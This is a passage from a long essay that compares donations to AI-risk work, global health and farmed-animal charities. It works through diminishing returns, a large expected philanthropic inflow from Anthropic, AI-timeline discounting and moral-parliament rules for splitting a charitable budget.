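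A donor who consistently applies an aversion to causing harm may also find little to support. When Rethink Priorities launched a new fund in May 2026, Vasco Grilo argued in the comments that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use for feed, and so affect enormous numbers of ants and termites in the soil. Nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad. A donor who gives harm extra weight might then prefer to do nothing about hens, and the same problem arises for most other causes. Duffy replied that the model leaves out such indirect effects because researchers don't yet know enough to estimate them. That is reasonable, but helping hens looks safe partly because the model ignores ways it might go wrong.

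*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that a moderately cautious donor can also reduce her risk by splitting her money. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, giving to both raises the chance of doing some good to 75%. Splitting helps much less with extinction, because $100 million is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe however it is divided among Duffy's plausible projects.

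### What the study leaves out

Some of Duffy's assumptions favour existential-risk work. Every project has a positive expected value by design, and a backfire is usually much smaller than a success. If backfires were as large as successes, scenario 3 would avert about 22 DALYs per $1,000, hardly more than nets, instead of 88, and scenario 1 would avert about 5. Clatterbuck similarly said in her talk that the chance of backfiring matters most when the possible reduction in risk is small, which is the realistic case.

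Other assumptions favour animals and global health. Duffy assumed that money for these causes always has some effect, provided the animals are sentient, and that it carries little risk of harm. Her high welfare ranges also depend on assuming hedonism. She did not model diminishing returns as each cause receives more money.

The comparison with nets also treats future people unevenly. It counts people born over the next 150 years as a benefit of preventing extinction, but leaves out the descendants of a child saved from malaria. If each generation has just enough children to replace itself, at about the age of thirty, saving one child adds about 330 years of life over that period instead of 80. Nets would then gain at least as much as AI-risk work from counting the next few generations. The gain for nets is probably smaller than this, because some parents who lose a child have another.

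### Later models

Rethink Priorities' 2026 Cross-Cause Fund uses a larger model to divide donations among causes. The model does not give a new figure for AI work over the next few generations. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that some of the moral views in the model cover only about the next 100 years. But the examples in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* include people living more than 500 years from now, so their scores can't replace Duffy's. For global health, the new model gives about 20 years of healthy life per $1,000, almost the same as her 19.

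The model adds a form of caution that Duffy's study lacked by discounting the most optimistic results. It gives full weight to the lowest 97.5% of simulated results, 1% weight at the 99th percentile, and none above the 99.9th. Suppose that in 100 simulations a project gains 1,000 units once, loses 10 units nine times and otherwise does nothing. Its average result is a gain of 9.1 units. With almost no weight on the best result, the average becomes a loss of about 0.9 units.

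In one of the published examples, this change lowers the AI fund's score from 1.1 × 10³⁰ to −2.7 × 10³¹, while GiveWell's falls only from 20,024 to 19,796. The AI scores are large because they include the far future, which magnifies both harm and benefit. Counting only the next few generations would make the loss far smaller, but might not turn it into a gain.

A simpler setting multiplies all harms by five. In scenario 1, this raises the weight on causing a catastrophe from 0.7 to 3.6 in a million, which is more than the 2.2 in a million for preventing one. Scenario 4 still passes easily, with 16 in a million for preventing a catastrophe and 2.7 for causing one.

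The 2026 model also treats doubt about animals' moral status as a risk. Helping an animal that has a 50% chance of feeling as much pain as a human has the same expected value as helping one that certainly feels half as much, but helping the first might achieve nothing. For cautious donors, that makes shrimp a worse choice than hens, because it is less certain that shrimp feel pain.

The most important revision for the comparison with AI is to the number of hens a dollar helps. In a comment on the fund's first round of grants, described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy put this number at about 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. She combined Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate for The Humane League with the charity's own figures, which she adjusted for how much sooner the campaigns free hens and then cut by 70% because new campaigns probably achieve less. She acknowledged that the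 result still relies largely on the average results of past spending.

titotal's reconstruction of the earlier estimates had about 25 hens per dollar. If Duffy's 2023 study used a similar number, the new one would lower her figures for hens from 1,132 and 73 DALYs per $1,000 to about 450 and 30. Lifland's AI estimate would then be nearly level with hens at Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges if the next few generations count, but hens would still do about four times as much good if only people alive now do.

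## What the next donation buys

The comparisons so far have used a fixed cost for doing a given amount of good in each cause, but that cost rises as funders use up the best opportunities. This matters more than it did in 2022 because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders and staff have pledged more to charity than AI safety, farmed animal groups and GiveWell's charities would together spend in forty years at the present rate.

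### How fast returns fall

Researchers often assume that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the money spent on a problem buys the same amount of progress. If *M* is the money already spent and *k* is a constant for how readily the problem yields to money, then:

**total good = *k* ln *M*, so the next dollar does *k*/*M***

If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its funding, a tenfold rise in funding cuts the value of the next dollar tenfold. The average value per dollar falls more slowly. If a field's funding has grown a hundredfold since it began, its average dollar has done about 4.6 times as much good as its next one will (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). Nuño Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point was an average over everything the AI safety field had spent. If that field's funding has grown a hundredfold, the next basis point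 would cost about $125 million.

Benjamin Todd's best guess was that work on existential risk has logarithmic returns throughout, perhaps after a short early stage in which returns rise. At his guess of $10 billion, removing the first percentage point of risk would save lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would be less than twice as cheap. A logarithmic curve gives these two costs if the field had already spent about $1.1 billion, because each step then multiplies the total by ten. The same curve gives the price at each stage, which Todd did not work out:

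| Total spent so far | Price of the next basis point | Cost per life, if a catastrophe kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | $26 million | $32 |
| $11 billion | $260 million | $320 |
| $111 billion | $2.6 billion | $3,200 |

The price reaches the near-term break-even of $3.6 billion per basis point once the field has spent about $156 billion. It reaches the lower break-even of $1 billion, which allows for catastrophes that come late, after about $43 billion of spending.

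Todd expected funders to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the coming decades. They would fund the cheap opportunities whether or not a particular donor gave, so her money would go to the opportunities that remained, where he thought returns might be 10 to 100 times lower than for the first billion. He therefore doubted that near-termists should give to the cause.

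Todd's argument depends on those decades. If AI becomes dangerous in five or ten years, much of the money will come too late, and a donation made today adds to a much smaller total. People who expect AI soon should therefore be less worried about diminishing returns than he was, unless the money also comes soon.

Lifland doubted that the early money had been so productive. Researchers had not yet agreed on what the problem of AI safety was or how to approach it, so there may have been no easy opportunities to take. He also thought it unclear whether past efforts had done more good than harm, apart from those that brought people into the field. If he is right, the start of the curve is flatter than Todd supposed, and the next dollar could do more than the average one did, though the poor record of past efforts suggests it could also do very little.

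### Everything to one cause?

Alexander had asked Lifland whether ranking AI risk first meant that the movement should put all its money there, or only do so until something else became better. He also asked whether that point had already come, given how much trouble longtermist funds had finding things to pay for.

Which causes a donor should fund depends on how much money she has. On Lifland's figures, saving a life costs $375 through AI-risk work, $450 through animal charities and $4,500 through global health. With logarithmic returns, the cost of saving a life through a cause rises in proportion to the cause's funding. AI-risk work therefore ties with animal charities once its funding has grown by a fifth. After that, a funder should increase both together, and should give nothing more to global health until AI funding is twelve times its original level and animal funding ten times. A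 foundation with billions can raise these costs a lot, so it will usually fund several causes. A donor with $10,000 can't change them, so she should give all of it to the top-ranked cause if she wants to do the most expected good.

Coefficient Giving reasons this way about its own grants. In December 2025 it said it expected its 2026 funding for GiveWell to "roughly equalize" cost-effectiveness.

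Lifland agreed that nobody should put everything into AI risk based on his rough numbers, but he thought it would be very surprising if concern for future people made no difference to how much a funder should spend on it. A near-termist stops when a basis point of risk reduction costs more than the break-even price, while a longtermist who expects trillions of future people should keep paying far beyond that price. They may therefore agree about spending the first billion dollars on AI risk but completely disagree about spending the hundredth billion.

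### What each cause receives now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grantmakers in AI safety. Their grants add up to about $570 million in 2025, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. The expected total of $1.85 billion for 2026 is too high, because it includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for all catastrophic risks and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Replacing that $1 billion with the roughly $530 million in Coefficient Giving grants that the bulletin identifies for 2026 brings the total to about $1.4 billion. None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

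| Cause | Yearly funding |
|---|---|
| AI safety | $570 million in 2025, $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion in 2026 |
| GiveWell's grants | $418 million in 2025, about $1 billion in 2026 |
| Farmed animals | $260 million to $300 million |

The GiveWell figures are from *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026). The growth comes largely from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 allocation from $175 million to $1 billion. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called this a "one-off surge". But the funder later promised $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, an average of $1.75 billion a year.

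For animals, the lower figure is from a Stray Dog Institute survey, which found that 211 groups in 50 countries spent a combined $259.6 million on farmed animals. Faunalytics' *Mapping Global Animal Advocacy Spending* summarises the survey. The higher figure is an estimate from within the animal advocacy movement.

When Alexander asked his question in 2022, effective altruists spent more on global health than on animals and AI risk combined. AI safety funders now give more than GiveWell does, and about five times as much as all donors combined give to help farmed animals.

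### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports what it and its staff have set aside for charity. At the offer price, the amounts are roughly:

| Source | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | Up to a year after the sale, with some shares free after about six months |
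| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those shares | $46 billion | No separate date |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |

All of it is in shares, so the totals change with the share price. The price had slipped to $87.64 by 23 November, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, which would make the founders' pledge worth around $160 billion.

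The founders' pledge is the largest amount and the least certain. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, but Anthropic's filing with the US regulator describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

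The employees' money is closer to reaching charities. About half the staff take part in the donation scheme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if she joined early and one if she joined recently. Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, though the restriction could end sooner, once the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Some of the shares will then sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take a tax deduction when they contribute and choose the charities later. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year, so the money can stay in them for years.

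What these donors want to fund is mostly unknown. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in an essay about the risks of AI, and his stated worry was wealth so concentrated that it "will break society". The Public Benefit Fund may support non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups, including workers affected by AI. The company has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, the only one of these causes that existential-risk donors would recognise as theirs.

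The staff may choose differently. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when he and Amodei were students, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, several people have predicted that most of the money will go to technical AI safety research and very little to campaigns to stop AI development, because the donors made their fortunes by developing it. If they are right, the new money will reduce the value of an additional dollar less for these campaigns than for research.

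### What a large inflow does to the next dollar

Suppose the employees' shares and the match are worth $75 billion, and donors spend the money evenly over ten years and divide it equally among the three causes. Each would get an extra $2.5 billion a year. With logarithmic returns in yearly funding, the next dollar would keep this much of its present value:

| Cause | Funding now | With $1 billion more a year | With $2.5 billion more a year |
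|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1.6 billion | 62% | 39% |
| GiveWell's grants | $1 billion | 50% | 29% |
| Farmed animals | $0.3 billion | 23% | 11% |

An equal increase in funding would reduce the value of the next dollar most in animal work, which has the least funding now. If cage-free campaigns do 100 times as much good per dollar as bed nets, as titotal estimated, they would still do about 37 times as much after each cause received another $2.5 billion a year. If the multiple is below ten, as Emily Oehlsen thought, it would fall below four. If all $7.5 billion a year went to AI safety instead, the next dollar there would do about a sixth as much good as it does today.

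The formula is a crude guide, and it probably exaggerates the fall in returns for global health. GiveWell's grants are small compared with what governments and aid agencies spend on health in poor countries, so doubling them does not double the money in the field. People in many more places also need the same nets and medicines. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell put $276 million into a single set of net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing to grow by securing more of the $15 phones that recipients need to receive the payments. Returns still fall, and GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have both lowered the standard a grant must meet.

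The estimate for animals is more direct. One fund manager asked the four largest funds how much more they could use in 2026, and they proposed $185 million. After removing overlaps, weaker projects and money the funds lacked the staff to assess, she put the figure at about $120 million, and thought it could at least double in 2027. She expected this money to do about as well as cage-free campaigns, to within a factor of ten. If the new projects are a tenth as effective, titotal's multiple of 100 falls to 10, and AI-risk work at Todd's price of $100 million per basis point overtakes them. Her estimate comes from people who would receive the money, and $120 million is far less than Anthropic's staff could give.

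The value of an extra donation to AI safety may already have fallen. Todd estimated that under $300 million was spent on the main existential risks in 2021, and AI safety alone now gets about five times that. If Lifland's estimate of $375 per life was right at the earlier level of funding, logarithmic returns would raise it to about $1,900, which is still below GiveWell's figure. But Lifland's estimate per year of life, which allows for when the catastrophe would come, would rise from $17 to $85, compared with $56 for bed nets. A near-termist who was persuaded by Lifland's numbers in 2022 would need to adjust them for the increase in funding.

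There is some evidence that returns have held up better than this. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. With logarithmic returns, the value of the last dollar should have dropped by over two-thirds, but a staff member wrote that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. A funder's opinion of its own recent grants is weak evidence, but one plausible explanation is that the team had been turning away good projects because it had nobody to assess them. The constant *k* may also have risen, since researchers now have much more capable systems to study and more governments are paying attention.

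The same shortage could make the new money less useful. By one count, only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants seriously. If that number doesn't grow, more of the donated money will sit unspent. Global health has a similar problem. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asks whether there will be enough concrete plans, and enough people able to carry them out, for the billions that may arrive.

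Small donors have to consider what large funders would do anyway. If Coefficient Giving will pay for everything above GiveWell's standard, a private donation to GiveWell only frees some of Coefficient Giving's money for something else. This gives small donors a reason to look for projects that large funders can't or won't support. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, can't fund political campaigns and faces tight limits on paying for lobbying, whereas an individual can do both. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants.

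The expected inflow is also a reason to give sooner, while funding is lower and the next dollar does more. But charities shouldn't hire in anticipation of that money. One commenter recalled the FTX Future Fund, which suddenly expanded AI safety funding in 2022 and then collapsed. People had left well-paid jobs to start organisations, and then had to compete for less money than before.

### Making AI go well for animals

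Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) applies the inverse relation between funding and value to the question of how AI will affect animals. Dickens had once set that question aside because he thought animals would probably be fine if AI did what people wanted. But if there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would be good for animals, there is still a 20% chance that it would be bad for them, and work on that problem gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to funding, the next dollar does more good when spent on that problem than on AI safety.

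The 20% chance that AI is bad for animals applies only if AI is aligned. Dickens puts the chance of doom at around 50%, so the chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals is half of 20%, or 10%. That is a fifth of the chance of doom, so the argument works on his own numbers. If the two outcomes are equally bad and equally easy to prevent, the next dollar does the same good in both fields when AI-for-animals gets a fifth as much as AI safety, or about $320 million a year, which is more than the whole farmed animal movement spends. The argument is stronger for someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%, because an aligned AI that is bad for animals would then be nearly twice as likely as doom.

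But dividing by funding makes almost any neglected cause look excellent, because *k*/*M* grows without limit as *M* approaches zero. The first few people in a new field often achieve little because they are still working out what to do. Todd allowed for rising returns up to about the first $100 million or 100 people. AI-for-animals is at that stage, and its projects, such as training language models to give more weight to animals, have no track record. A near-termist also has to ask how much of the harm would come within the next few decades, and how much animals count.

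Dickens still gives to groups working on existential risk. He thinks AI safety would be a better cause than AI-for-animals if both had equal funding. Within AI safety, he most favors advocacy for stopping the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe, and this work may be as neglected as AI-for-animals. A pause would also give people more time to work on animals. He calls it a bad plan, but less bad than the others he has heard of.

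### If transformative AI comes soon

AI could also lower the value of the next dollar given to health or animal welfare, even if spending on those causes doesn't rise. Many of their projects produce their benefits over many years. A law that improves conditions on farms does good every year it remains in force, and a child's education raises her earnings for decades. If AI transforms the world in the meantime, the later benefits may never come, either because everybody is dead or because the project has become irrelevant.

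One Forum writer built this into a model of how a near-termist should spend. He multiplies each year's benefit by the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived, which works like an extra discount rate. If the chance of arrival is *h* each year, a benefit due in year *t* keeps (1 − *h*)^*t* of its value. The table shows how much this leaves for three kinds of project, assuming that AI's arrival wipes out all later benefits:

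| Project | 3% chance a year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps for the next 2 years | 96% | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Helps for the next 15 years | 79% | 68% | 48% | 26% |
| Starts helping after 15 years, then lasts 15 more | 50% | 31% | 10% | 1% |

A 3% chance each year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives roughly matches the forecast of the experts who gave 2050 as their median date. If the chance is 10% a year, AGI is as likely as not to arrive within six and a half years.

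The writer concluded that near-termists should move some money towards projects that do good quickly, and perhaps prepare to spend everything if they get a year's warning. If a quick project does only a quarter as much good in total as one that starts helping after 15 years, the slow project is still better at 5% a year, but at 10% the quick one does about twice as much good.

The middle row best matches a cage-free campaign, whose effects titotal assumed would last 15 years. Even at a discount rate of 10% a year, the campaign keeps nearly half its value. Halving a multiple of 100 matters little compared with the disagreement over how much a hen can suffer. The discount matters far more for research into wild animal welfare, because that research may not help any animal for decades.

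If AI may bring cures, the discount can also favour treatments that keep people alive until those cures arrive. One commenter suggested that HIV therapy might be too expensive to fund for a lifetime but worth funding for a year or so, and that cheaper nets that wear out quickly might be good enough. The argument would be considerably stronger if people could then live much longer, as Bostrom hopes.

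Another commenter thought the idea was close to parody, because a donor who believes that AI is about to change everything should try to influence how it goes instead of rushing to fund short-term relief. The writer replied that a great deal of money is already earmarked for near-term causes and that the people in charge of it still have to choose among projects. The objection applies better to donors who can choose any cause, but they still need a reason to think their money can affect how AI goes. Someone who expects a catastrophe in three years and sees no way to prevent it may do more good by relieving pain in the meantime.

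### Why the other causes keep their value

Some people go further and argue that AI makes health and animal work pointless. They say that if AI kills everyone, the children saved from malaria will die too, and if AI goes well, it will cure malaria and replace meat without help from today's charities.

The first half of this argument holds only if extinction is nearly certain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. A child saved today then has an 80% chance of living another 80 years and a 20% chance of living another ten, which averages 66. At $4,500 per life saved, the cost per year of life rises from $56 to $68. It would rise to $450 if everyone were certain to die in ten years, but few people are that pessimistic. Even in that case, a cage-free promise that would have lasted 15 years would still spare hens from cages for ten.

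The second half leaves out the people who would die in the meantime. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if AI ended the disease in 2031, some three million people would die of it before then. Once a treatment is invented, somebody also has to test it, manufacture it and get it to remote villages, and a government has to allow all this. AI may speed up each step, but it is much less likely to remove them all within a few years.

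Animals may have to wait longer, because their problem is partly that most people want cheap meat and eggs. An AI that faithfully serves those people could help farmers fit more birds into a barn. Egg producers could use it to lobby against welfare laws as easily as campaigners could use it to lobby for them. If people's values when powerful AI arrives influence what it does afterwards, it becomes more important to persuade people to care about animals before then, and ordinary animal advocacy is one way to do that.

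A more cautious suggestion is for donors to wait until they can see what AI has changed. But a field that loses its funding also loses its staff, who may not return. One animal advocate, who thinks AI makes projects that produce results quickly three or four times better relative to slower ones, would still keep wild animal research going on a small budget. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the research will matter in twenty years, rebuilding the field from nothing would cost much more than maintaining it. Some funders are adapting their grants instead. According to the newsletter *August 2026* (2026), Coefficient Giving invited proposals worth $10 million to $30 million for health and wellbeing projects suited to an era of transformative AI.

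## How a moral parliament divides a budget

A donor who knew exactly what a dollar buys in each cause might still not know where to give, because she might be unsure which moral view is right. She might think there is a 30% chance that longtermism is true, a 40% chance that only people living now or soon matter, and a 30% chance that animals matter enough to come first. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they call the probability she gives each view her credence in it. Alexander hoped moral parliaments would turn such doubts into a sensible spread of giving, but how widely a parliament spreads the money depends on its rules.

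### Why the values don't simply add up

People usually handle uncertainty about facts by comparing expected values. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, explains why this is harder with moral theories. Suppose an action adds 5 units to the world's total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2 units, as creating a fairly happy person might. Someone unsure whether the total or the average matters needs an exchange rate between the two, and neither theory provides one. Theories built on absolute prohibitions may not measure value in amounts.

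If the donor does find an exchange rate, the theory that puts the most at stake tends to determine her choice. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bed nets. A donor who counts every life equally under both views would put AI first even if her credence in longtermism were only about one in 4,000. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes her life to relieving their possible suffering because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find her choice odd but are not certain it is a mistake.

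### Delegates and an imaginary lottery

Bostrom first suggested a parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. In the version he published in 2009, each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability a person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever they decide.

Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes always wins. This gives the delegates a reason to make concessions even to small minorities, without leaving the person's decisions to chance. Someone 90% sure of egoism and 10% sure of utilitarianism might live selfishly most of the time and give part of her income to research on existential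 risk.

Bostrom called this a metaphor that left much undecided. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later invited readers to work out the details together. Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the idea its first formal treatment in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where they called the imaginary lottery "proportional chances voting".

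In their example, a woman named Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs also counts, 10% that even clams count, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed her most likely theory, she would eat the pie. The linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. But her parliament would probably choose the curry, because sixty of its hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, while nobody objects much to the curry.

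### One budget under five rules

Newberry and Ord point out that the rival rules for moral uncertainty resemble parliaments with different procedures. A simple example shows how far apart their results can be. These are the values that each worldview gives to a dollar spent on each cause:

| Worldview | Credence | AI risk | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
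| Near-term human | 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.8 means AI-risk work does four-fifths as much good per dollar as health work for people living now or soon. If health charities save a life for $4,500, AI-risk work saves one for about $5,600. The zeros and the assumption that every dollar does as much good as the last are simplifications.

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely theory, which here means giving everything to health. But the result depends on how the donor counts theories. Suppose she splits the near-term human view into two versions, one that covers only people alive today and one that adds the next few generations, and gives each 20% credence. The longtermist and animal views now tie for first place, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

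Another rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. The donor multiplies each value by her credence and adds:

- AI risk: 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = **0.62**
- Health: 0.4 × 1 = **0.40**
- Animals: 0.3 × 1 = **0.30**

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the whole budget to AI risk in this case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this rule, partly because the rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The rule can also divide the money. If returns in each cause were logarithmic and nobody else funded any of them, the best split would follow the ratio 0.62 : 0.40 : 0.30, or about 47% to AI risk, 30% to health and 23% to animals.

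In approval voting, delegates support every option they consider good enough. Rethink Priorities has built software that simulates moral parliaments, and its paper *Metanormative Methods* explains that the simulated delegates normally approve any option worth at least 80% of their favourite. If the whole budget must go to one cause, AI risk just meets this threshold for the near-term human delegates. It gets 70% approval, against 40% for health and 30% for animals, so it takes the whole budget. With a threshold of 81%, health would win. If the delegates can also vote on mixed budgets, a split of 80% for AI risk and 20% for health gets the same 70% approval as giving everything to AI risk, so the rule needs a way to break the tie.

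The donor could also split the budget by credence, giving 30% to AI risk, 40% to health and 30% to animals. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) argues that many people find this natural and that large funders already do something similar. In its version, each worldview has a representative who owns a share of the money and can make deals with the others. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) set out an earlier form of the idea.

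### Bargaining over the budget

To predict which deal the representatives would make, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash. It picks the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains, measured from what they would get if they failed to agree. A deal that gives two people 4 units each (4 × 4 = 16) beats one that gives them 2 and 6 (2 × 6 = 12). Nash proved that for bargainers of equal power, this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

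- Changing the units in which someone measures value doesn't change the result.
- No other available option is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Bargainers in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the donor's credence, so that likelier theories have more influence. If *U* is the value of a budget to a worldview, *d* its value if talks fail and *p* the credence, the representatives maximise:

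**(*U*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*U*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × (*U*₃ − *d*₃)^*p*₃**

Suppose that without a deal nobody spends anything, so each *d* is zero. If *a*, *h* and *n* are the shares for AI risk, health and animals, the product is:

***a*^0.3 × (*h* + 0.8*a*)^0.4 × *n*^0.3**

Moving a dollar from health to AI risk gives the longtermist representative 1 and takes only 0.2 from the near-term human representative. Each such move raises the product, until health has nothing left. The product is then proportional to *a*^0.7 × *n*^0.3, which is highest when the shares match the exponents. The budget is therefore 70% for AI risk, 30% for animals and nothing for health.

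The result changes if each representative can spend its own share separately when talks fail. Separate spending is worth 0.30 each to the longtermist and animal representatives. It is worth 0.64 to the near-term human representative, who gets 0.40 from health and 0.24 from the longtermist's spending on AI risk. The near-term human representative would get only 0.56 from the 70/0/30 budget and therefore refuses it.

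No other deal works either. The animal representative won't accept less than 30% for animals, which leaves at most 70% for the other two causes. The longtermist won't accept less than 30% for AI risk. Each dollar spent on AI risk is worth 0.2 less to the near-term human representative than a dollar spent on health, so the most that representative can get is 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.64. The representative already gets this much from separate spending, so the budget stays at 30/40/30.

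Under Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery, each delegate would get the same expected value as from separate spending, so the delegates have nothing to gain from a deal. If they all vote for their own causes, health wins the whole budget with 40 of the 100 votes. But they could also all vote for a 30/40/30 budget, which each values exactly as much as the lottery. Proportional chances voting doesn't determine which they would choose.

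### If AI-risk work does less for the living

Now suppose AI-risk work is worth only 0.2 on the near-term human view, equivalent to saving a life for $22,500. The most likely theory still favours health, and splitting by credence still gives 30/40/30. The expected choiceworthiness of AI-risk work falls to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, just below health's 0.40, so maximising it gives health the whole budget. Health also wins the approval vote, because the near-term human delegates no longer approve of AI-risk work.

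In bargaining from zero, moving a dollar from health to AI risk now costs the near-term human representative 0.8, so the transfer stops much sooner. At the best budget, an extra dollar must raise the product by the same proportion wherever it goes. If *X* is the value to the near-term human representative, *h* + 0.2*a*, this requires:

**0.3/*a* + 0.08/*X* = 0.4/*X* = 0.3/*n***

The solution is *X* = 0.4, which gives 37.5% to AI risk, 32.5% to health and 30% to animals. If separate spending is the fallback, the representatives again reach no deal, because the near-term human representative already has the highest value available, 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.46.

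| Rule | Budget if AI risk is worth 0.8 (AI/health/animals) | Budget if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | 0/100/0 | 0/100/0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100/0/0 | 0/100/0 |
| Approval voting between causes | 100/0/0 | 0/100/0 |
| Split by credence | 30/40/30 | 30/40/30 |
| Nash bargaining from zero | 70/0/30 | 37.5/32.5/30 |
| Nash bargaining from separate spending | 30/40/30 | 30/40/30 |

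Splitting by credence gives the same allocation in both columns, but the cost of reducing AI risk still matters. If AI-risk work saved living people more cheaply than health charities did, as Lifland estimated, the near-term human representative would fund it too, and the split would be 70/0/30. A donor who divides her money among worldviews therefore still has to work out which cause is best according to each.

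### When a deal is possible

Separate spending is wasteful when two worldviews favour opposing causes. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who thinks creating happy people is equally likely to be good or wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. If both value a dollar spent on bed nets at 3, compared with 10 for their own favourite, they do better by giving everything to nets. Spending could cancel out in the same way for a donor torn between Bostrom's case for hastening AI and a longtermist case for banning it.

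Two representatives can also make a deal when their worldviews share a good second choice. If their budgets are equal, pooling them is worthwhile when each representative values the joint project more than half as much as their own favourite. Rethink Priorities expects few such compromises among longtermist, near-term human and animal worldviews, because each focuses mainly on beneficiaries who count for much less under the others.

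The main example allows a deal that benefits everyone if the donor adds work on making AI go well for animals. Suppose the longtermist and animal representatives both value this work at 0.6 per dollar, while the near-term human representative gives it no value and values AI-risk work at 0.2. Spending 53% of the budget on the new work and 47% on health is then better for everyone than spending separately. The value to the longtermist and animal representatives rises from 0.30 to about 0.32 each, and the value to the near-term human representative rises from 0.46 to 0.47. If the near-term human representative values AI-risk work at 0.8, no such deal exists, because that representative would lose too much when the longtermist stopped funding it.

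### Who sets the credences

None of these rules specifies what the donor's credences should be. In a foundation, whoever chooses the credences largely decides the budget, and could choose them to justify grants the staff already want to make. Newberry and Ord take the credences as given, as do most writers on moral uncertainty.

Mistakes in the credences affect the budget much more under some rules than others. In the version where AI-risk work is worth 0.2, suppose the donor moves two points of credence from the near-term human view to longtermism. Expected choiceworthiness is now 0.396 for AI risk and 0.38 for health, so if she maximizes it, her whole budget switches from health to AI risk. If she splits the budget by credence, only 2% of it moves. Nobody can give a precise reason for choosing 38% over 40%, and this is a good practical argument for splitting, even for a donor who finds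 expected choiceworthiness more convincing in theory.

### Comparing values across theories

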